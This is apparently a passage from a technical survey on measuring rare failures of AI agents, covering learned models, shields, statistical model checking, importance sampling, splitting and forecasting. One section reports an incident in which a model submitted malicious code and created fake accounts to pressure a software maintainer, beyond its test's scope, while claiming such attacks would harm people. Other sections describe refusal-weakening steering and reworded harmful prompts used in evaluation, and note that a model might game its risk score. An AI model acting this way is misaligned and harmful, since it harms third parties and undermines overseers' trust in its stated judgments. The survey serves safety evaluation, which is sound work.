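The second experiment used a real vision network to estimate the position of a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The verified probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 for two starting states, both with the car already close to the top and moving at or near full speed. Peper and colleagues validated this model only on new runs with the same image noise, so they did not report how the test for a changed environment performs with camera images.

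### Simplified networks on unfamiliar data

A model can match a system closely on familiar data and diverge from it elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small networks to close brackets in the right order, then simplified only the part that determines which earlier brackets each network draws on.

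One simplification compressed the relevant numbers to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. An analyst who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

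Another simplification made the network draw on only one earlier bracket at a time. This version also matched the original on new patterns, but not when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper patterns, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. For a safety analysis, this is more worrying than if the simplified version had done worse, because searching it for errors would miss some that the original makes.

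Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks, which they trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The largest effect came from simplifying a component that helps the network copy words from earlier in the text. For repeated words, the simplified network's agreement with the original fell to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unfamiliar languages. These figures include only characters that the original predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the simplified networks reproduced its mistakes.

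This probably happens because compression keeps the distinctions that vary most in the data used to fit it. A distinction that matters only in unfamiliar cases may vary little in that data and disappear. State abstractions chosen for their fit to old traces have the same weakness. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gap, though a weakly represented distinction could still be lost. They used networks that are tiny by present standards and simplified one component at a time. But Xu and colleagues' surrogate had the same problem with unfamiliar parking slots, so it isn't confined to such networks.

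### Answers about an action

Asking a language model whether it would take an action is also a poor substitute for recording what it does. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, although no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of the 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and compared the model's actions with its answers to direct questions. Mythos 5 frequently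 attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A question and a task are different inputs, so an analyst who based a behaviour model on such answers would have set the probability of an attack too low.

### Shields built from learned models

A shield is a program that uses a model to predict which of an agent's available actions are unsafe and blocks them. If the model correctly and completely represents everything relevant to safety, the shield can rule out violations, or limit their probability when the environment is random. In 2022, two groups instead learned the model while an agent was training by reinforcement learning, so their shields started with no information about the dangers.

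In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) used the MDP version of ALERGIA to learn a new MDP after every 1,000 training episodes from all the traces collected so far. They built a new shield from each MDP. For each action, the shield calculates the highest probability of staying safe over the next two steps. It blocks the action if this probability is less than 95% of that for the best available action.

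This threshold is relative, so it doesn't limit the total risk. If the best action has a 50% chance of staying safe, the shield also allows one with a 48% chance. Even where a perfectly safe action exists, the shield allows one with a 5% risk of failure. An agent that took such a risk at 20 successive steps would have a 64% chance of failing.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learned automata without probabilities. Merging states lets their shield block an action that has never failed in the current situation but has failed in one that looks similar. The standard algorithm merges two states unless the traces contradict the merge. Early in training, this made the shield block many safe actions, so Waga and colleagues merge states only if they share a sufficiently long recorded future.

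Their theorem guarantees safety if the learned automaton contains every behaviour of the real system. Blocking actions makes this harder, because the agent no longer generates the traces that would complete the automaton. They argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit if episodes are long enough and the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, but this does not guarantee safety after finite training.

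### Actions that nobody has tried

A shield also needs a rule for actions that the agent has never taken in a given state. Blocking them all would prevent the agent from learning, so both groups allow them during training. Waga and colleagues assume that an untried action leads to a safe state, while Tappler and colleagues assume that it leaves the state unchanged. Either way, the agent usually has to encounter a danger, or one like it, before the shield can block the actions that lead to it.

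For the shield that stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues propose the opposite rule, which treats untried actions as unsafe. This is the better default for an agent in service, but it doesn't cover unseen outcomes of actions the agent has tried. An action tried once without failure gets a recorded failure probability of zero. As with the maximum in TriCEGAR's MDP, it would be more cautious to use the upper end of an interval for this probability, or to require a minimum number of attempts.

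### How many violations remained

Waga and colleagues trained agents on seven tasks, 30 times each. Training with their shield produced the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour on every task, but the benefit varied. Compared with training without a shield, the number of these episodes fell by about 77% in a car-racing game. It fell by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a small grid where a robot must avoid walls and another robot.

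The shield also affected what the agents learned. It raised the share of test episodes in which the best taxi controllers avoided damage to the taxi from 57% to 100%. In the robot grid, it lowered the share of safe test episodes from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked some useful exploration there, because it treated harmless actions as similar to dangerous ones.

Tappler and colleagues tested the shield in 24 grids with slippery tiles and pits, using three layouts in eight sizes each. The shield reduced falls in the larger grids of two layouts but made almost no difference in the third, where the pits were farther from the best routes. In the largest grid with walls, all 30 shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not reach it reliably after 30,000.

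The shield offered little protection at the start. In one mid-sized grid, nearly every early evaluation ended in a pit, and shielded agents began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 training episodes. Unshielded agents took about twice as long. Tappler and colleagues state that their method cannot enforce absolute safety, since the agent must experience some safety violations to learn from them. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator, but if an agent has access to live systems, the first failures used to train its shield should come from a sandbox.

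### When to retest, relearn or discard

What an analyst can keep depends on which part of the system changed.

| Change | What remains usable | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New shares of familiar tasks or users | The chain, if its states keep the kinds of task apart | Recompute the risk with the new shares, and compare common transitions with new runs |
| New prompt or language model | The property, the old counterexamples and a first draft of the states | Discard the probabilities, recheck the states and relearn |
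| New tool or permission | The old traces, as evidence about the old set-up only | Block the tool until sandbox runs cover it, and retest the use of the old tools |
| New site, camera or sensor | The handwritten parts, such as the controller and the physics | Relearn the perception part |
| New monitor or shield, or a new threshold | The traces from before the change | Make the intervention part of the state, and test blocked actions in a sandbox |

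It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. Replaying old counterexamples shows whether known failures still occur, and comparing common transitions can quickly reveal that the agent has changed. Suppose the chain predicts a new patch after 80% of failed test runs, but the updated agent writes one after only 60 of the next 100. An unchanged agent would write so few patches in less than one in 100,000 such samples, if the 100 cases are independent. The analyst should then discard the chain's probabilities, even if nobody has seen a new kind of failure.

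Passing this comparison does not show that an earlier claim about rare failures still holds. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 300 new runs still have a 74% chance of all ending safely. The analyst must restart the count of safe runs from zero after an update unless they can defend a limit on *k*.

The analyst should pool old and new traces only if a comparison gives no sign of a difference and the conditions that affect the failure were the same. In the example with the warnings, pooling turned two correct estimates into a misleading one.

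An operator may not know that a system has changed, because users gradually find new uses for an agent and a provider may update a hosted model without notice. The operator should therefore log the model version, prompt, tool list and monitor settings with every trace, and repeat the comparison on a schedule. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold than a single check. If an agent hasn't changed, twenty independent weekly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of raising at least one. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per check keeps the total below 5%, but real changes then take longer to detect.

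## Deciding between a learned model and direct testing

An analyst needs runs of the system to learn a model, and could also use those runs to count failures directly. Before building a model, the analyst should ask what it would add over spending the same time on more runs.

### An equal-time comparison

Wang and colleagues tested this in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* They used randomly generated Markov chains and six published benchmarks with known probabilities, including a protocol that hides who sent a message and a hardware design built from unreliable gates.

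One learner was a version of the ALERGIA state-merging algorithm. The other was the researchers' own genetic algorithm, which starts with one state for each possible observation and adds states as long as the balance between fit and size improves. The alternative to learning was statistical model checking in PRISM, a widely used model checker.

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and measured its error relative to the true probability. Statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than either learning method. The genetic algorithm usually did better than state merging, especially with 20 or 30 minutes. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but its estimates could be far off for larger ones. In some cases the error rose and fell as the amount of data grew, so an analyst who did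 not know the true probability could not tell which result to trust.

The time limit explains part of the gap, because a learner spends time merging states while plain sampling keeps drawing runs. The merging time matters less for an agent whose runs take a minute each. A learner can also merge the wrong states, which can't happen when testing only counts failures. Bazille and colleagues showed that when the states are known, learning a chain for one failure property takes no more runs than direct estimation.

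The timed comparison excluded three benchmarks. In a protocol that resends lost messages a limited number of times, the event of interest was so rare that it never appeared in the traces, so the learned models gave it probability zero. Plain sampling also fails in this case. A contract-signing protocol had dozens of integer variables, and learning a model of it would have taken days without a state abstraction.

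The third was a protocol in which computers elect a leader. The true probability of having a leader within *L* rounds jumps as *L* increases, but the learned model's curve was smooth and clearly wrong for *L* = 3, 4 and 5. The sampling results were consistent with the true curve.

A learned model can give wrong probabilities when it merges states that behave differently. Suppose a leader election cannot succeed before round three, and each round from then on succeeds with probability 0.8. Elections last 3.25 rounds on average, so a chain with a single state for "no leader yet" learns a success probability of 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31 per round. The chain therefore gives a 52% chance of a leader within two rounds, when the true chance is zero.

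### The water plant's 97%

Wang and colleagues also studied two kinds of system from which they had only one long recording. One was a water treatment plant, where they modelled three of about 50 sensors. They tested the learned chains on 7,000 readings from another day. The chains assigned the next reading an average probability of over 0.97 for two sensors and 0.99 for the third.

These figures are not evidence about rare failures. The readings change slowly, so a chain can score well by predicting that little will change. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 readings, the test data have a 93% chance of containing no examples of it. In that case, a chain that leaves the failure out scores at least as well as one that includes it.

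The score is a geometric mean, the probability of the whole test recording raised to the power 1/7,000, so even a failure in the test data might barely affect it. If the chain gave one failure a probability of one in a million, the score would fall only from 0.990 to 0.988.

The other systems were simulated gene networks whose true long-run probabilities were known. For a network with 1,024 states, the mean squared error after 20,000 observations was 0.000000047. Its square root is about 0.0002, about a fifth of the average state's probability of 0.001. The estimate for a state with a true probability of 0.00001 could therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty without its error being unusually large.

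### What a model adds

A learned model can be used to check properties over unlimited time, such as whether an agent eventually answers every request. A finite run that ends with a request still open does not settle this. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulation can stop once it enters a group of states it can never leave. Detecting such a group from samples requires extra information, such as a lower bound on the system's transition probabilities. A model checker finds these groups directly in the learned chain. However, the result depends on which transitions the chain contains. If the agent never crashed in the traces, the chain may give a probability of 1 that the agent answers every request.

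An analyst can also use one learned model to check many properties, but stored traces offer much of the same benefit, because old runs can be checked without new sampling if the logs contain the necessary details. Testing several properties at once requires more confidence in each to keep the same overall confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a single property fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs requires 29,956 clean runs, and showing this for ten properties with 95% confidence overall requires about 53,000.

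A stronger reason to learn a model is that it can help explain failures. A chain such as those in ATLAS shows the sequences of situations that led to failures, which a count of three failures does not. It also gives the risk at each state partway through a run, which a monitor needs.

Some systems cannot be restarted. Wang and colleagues considered statistical model checking inapplicable to the plant because they could not sample it many times. An analyst can still count failures per day. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, 30 days without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one every ten days. A learned chain can describe the plant's behaviour in more detail, but it adds no information about failures that are missing from the recording.

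### Statistical model checking and its intervals

Statistical model checking gives a confidence interval for the probability that a property holds. It needs almost no memory, whereas the memory needed to learn transition probabilities can grow with the square of the number of states. The usual tools sample from an executable model, but the same statistics apply to runs of a real system.

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as claimed, whatever that probability is. They found that many tools are unsound. A common cause is the textbook interval

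*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k*),

where *p̂* is the observed share and *k* is the number of runs. With no failures, *p̂* is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A system that fails in 1% of runs gets through 50 runs without a failure about 60% of the time, so this "95%" interval would be wrong in at least 60% of such tests. Budde and colleagues recommend the exact Clopper–Pearson interval instead.

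Even exact intervals lose their guarantee if the analyst recalculates them after every run and stops as soon as they are narrow enough. The analyst can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by allotting part of the permitted error to a rough first estimate and using that estimate to choose the number of further runs.

Sound intervals do not make rare failures cheap to measure. To estimate a probability *p* to within 10% of its value at 95% confidence, the analyst needs about

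*n* = (1.96/0.1)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

runs. This gives the 3.8 million runs mentioned earlier for *p* = 1 in 10,000. At a minute each, they would take more than seven years one after another. For one in a billion, the number is 384 billion.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that rarity does not hinder exhaustive model checking, which can compute a tiny probability without waiting for the event. But the model's probabilities must already be known. A learned model gets them from samples, so rarity becomes a problem again.

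### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs a modified system that fails more often, then corrects for the change. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of run *y* in the original system and *q*(*y*) its probability in the modified one. Each failing run counts as *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) instead of 1, and the estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, *N*.

Suppose an agent fails only if it makes three particular choices, each with probability 0.01. The failure probability is one in a million. In a modified version that makes each choice with probability 0.5, one run in eight fails. Each failure has weight (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, and an eighth of that is one in a million, which matches the original probability.

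Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance, from which the squared relative error is

(1 − *r* + *χ*²) / (*rN*).

Here *r* is the share of modified runs that fail, and *χ*² measures how unevenly the modification raises the probabilities of different failing runs. In the example, *χ*² is zero, so 1,000 runs give a relative standard error of 8.4%. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million runs to match that.

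The estimate can mislead when the agent has a way of failing that the modification does not make more common. Suppose the agent can also fail immediately because of a corrupted file, with probability nine in a million, and the modified version leaves this unchanged. The true failure probability is now ten in a million. There is a 99.1% chance that 1,000 modified runs include no corrupted file. In that case the estimate stays near one in a million, and all the observed weights are equal, so *χ*² appears to be zero when it is about 11,000. If one such failure occurs, its weight is 1, and the estimate jumps to about one in a thousand, a hundred times too high. Almost every individual estimate is therefore badly wrong, even though the estimator is correct on average.

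This method can also miss failures, even though it uses no learned behaviour model. Yang and colleagues state that observed weights cannot guarantee coverage of failures nobody has observed.

### Importance sampling for language models

For a language model, the modified system can be a less safe version of the same model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made one by adding a vector to the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse. They tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

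Importance sampling matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates. The method also needs the model's weights and a second language model to judge the answers, and this judge can misclassify them.

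The same experiments show that an estimate for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Yang and colleagues train the modified model to produce rarer events. A score rewards progress towards the event, and a penalty keeps the model from differing too much from the original. The score can reward a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, so training does not require an example of the complete failure. However, if the score favours only some ways to fail, the penalty cannot restore the others.

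The tests covered over 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, defined by which tokens appear in the output, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, with training included in the comparison. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. These events had reliable reference values to check the estimates against, which a real agent's failures would lack.

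### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Importance splitting does not change the system's probabilities. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) describes dividing a rare event into a series of less rare stages. The analyst runs the system until some runs reach the first stage, starts many new runs from those points, and repeats this for each later stage. The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares of runs that advance at each stage.

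For example, an agent might delete the only copy of a file after its backup fails and it then skips a check, chooses a destructive command and ignores a warning. If one run in ten advances at each of these four stages, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative standard error is about 19% at best, because runs restarted from the same situation are not fully independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs to reach 19%.

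Importance splitting requires the analyst to save a situation and restart from it. For an agent, that means copying the files, the tools' internal state and the conversation. The method also needs a measure of how close each situation is to failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) warns that splitting is ineffective when the failure is rare because of timing that the measure ignores. If an agent fails only when a backup takes over an hour, counting its mistakes will not identify the runs worth restarting.

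A learned chain can supply this measure, since it gives each state a probability of failure. As in surrogate-guided search, an inaccurate chain then mainly wastes runs, because the final estimate comes from the real system. Testing may still miss failures that bypass the chosen stages.

Splitting can also search over prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 queries. They need only the model's answers, not its weights. Because they generate the prompts with a mathematical procedure based on another model's vocabulary, they present the probabilities as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of what users will see.

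### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Importance sampling and splitting produce failures on purpose, which can be dangerous outside a sandbox. Forecasting is meant to avoid this by extrapolating from the inputs that came closest to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.

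On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, which is two thirds in the example below.

| Share of queries | Their probability of the behaviour is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Test set of 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test set of 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |

The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, although none of the 1,000 test queries came near that.

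In Jones and colleagues' main experiments, on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

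Even under that assumption, a small test set may not contain every kind of query. In the example, suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual encoding and has a 50% chance of producing the behaviour. The test set of 1,000 then has a 98% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 later queries have an 86% chance of containing at least one. If they do, the highest probability among them would be 50% rather than 1.7%.

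Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this error in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, first titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. With Jones and colleagues' settings, random noise usually makes the forecast too high, which is the cautious direction. A curved relationship can make it too high or too low, and a rare, high-risk kind of input missing from the test set makes it too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

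Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a simulated grid with traps. The training needs large sets of scored inputs, including the rare kinds, so it can't prepare the forecast for a kind of failure nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, and advise checking the model with measurements that weren't used in training.

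### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate between two models instead of between inputs. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version whose tendency to refuse has been largely removed. At each token, they mix the two models' raw scores for the next token, using a setting *α* that runs from 0 (the less safe version) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of *α* where compliance is common, then extend the trend to *α* = 1.

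In the reported trend, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as *α* rises. If the rate is 10% at *α* = 0.6, 3.2% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.8, the line gives 0.1% for the original model. A few hundred runs at these lower values of *α* can therefore estimate the rate of a failure that the same number of runs on the original model would probably not produce.

The thirtyfold reduction in runs applies to sorting requests, not to the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method separated those with at least one compliance in 100,000 attempts from those with none. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling that used up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling. But a method that estimated every probability as ten times too low would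 sort them equally well.

The straight line has been observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere. The approach also requires a variant in which the failure is common, and removing refusals may not make an agent more likely to delete the wrong directory by accident.

### A decision procedure

1. **State the claim.** Specify the failure, the conditions of use and the highest acceptable probability per run. If the claim is "never", use an over-approximation.
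2. **Calculate the cost of ordinary runs.** An upper limit of *p* takes about 3/*p* runs if none fail. Measuring *p* to within 10% takes about 384/*p*. A hundred sandboxed copies of an agent, each finishing a run every minute, complete about a million runs in a week. If all end safely, that supports a limit of about 1 in 336,000.
3. **If the budget is large enough, test directly.** Keep the traces, and learn a model from them if the analysis also needs explanations, risks in the middle of a run or answers about unlimited time.
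4. **If it is too small, choose a method that fits the available access.** The table lists the options.
5. **Reserve part of the budget for ordinary runs.** Use them to check the result, and report the limit they support separately.

| Access | Method | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Saved situations that can be restarted, and a measure of closeness to failure | Importance splitting | Estimate of the failure rate, with a search for routes that bypass the stages |
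| The model's weights, or the probability of each run in both versions | Importance sampling | Estimate of the failure rate, repeated with differently modified versions |
| A risk score for each input | Forecasting from the highest scores | Warning about larger numbers of similar inputs |
| A variant in which the failure is common | Extrapolation along the mixture | Ranking of the cases to test first |
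| Recordings only, with no restarts | Learned model, alongside a direct count | Explanation and monitoring |

Suppose an analyst can do 10,000 ordinary runs and wants to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If every run ends safely, the results support a limit of only about 1 in 3,300. Importance sampling might give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but the analyst should say that this estimate depends on the modified version covering the main ways to fail.

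The ordinary runs can refute such an estimate more easily than they can confirm it. The analyst should discard an estimate of 1 in 100,000 if three or more of 10,000 runs fail, because that would happen in fewer than one in 6,000 such tests if the estimate were correct. If no run fails, the estimate could still be ten times too low, because a system that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 safely.
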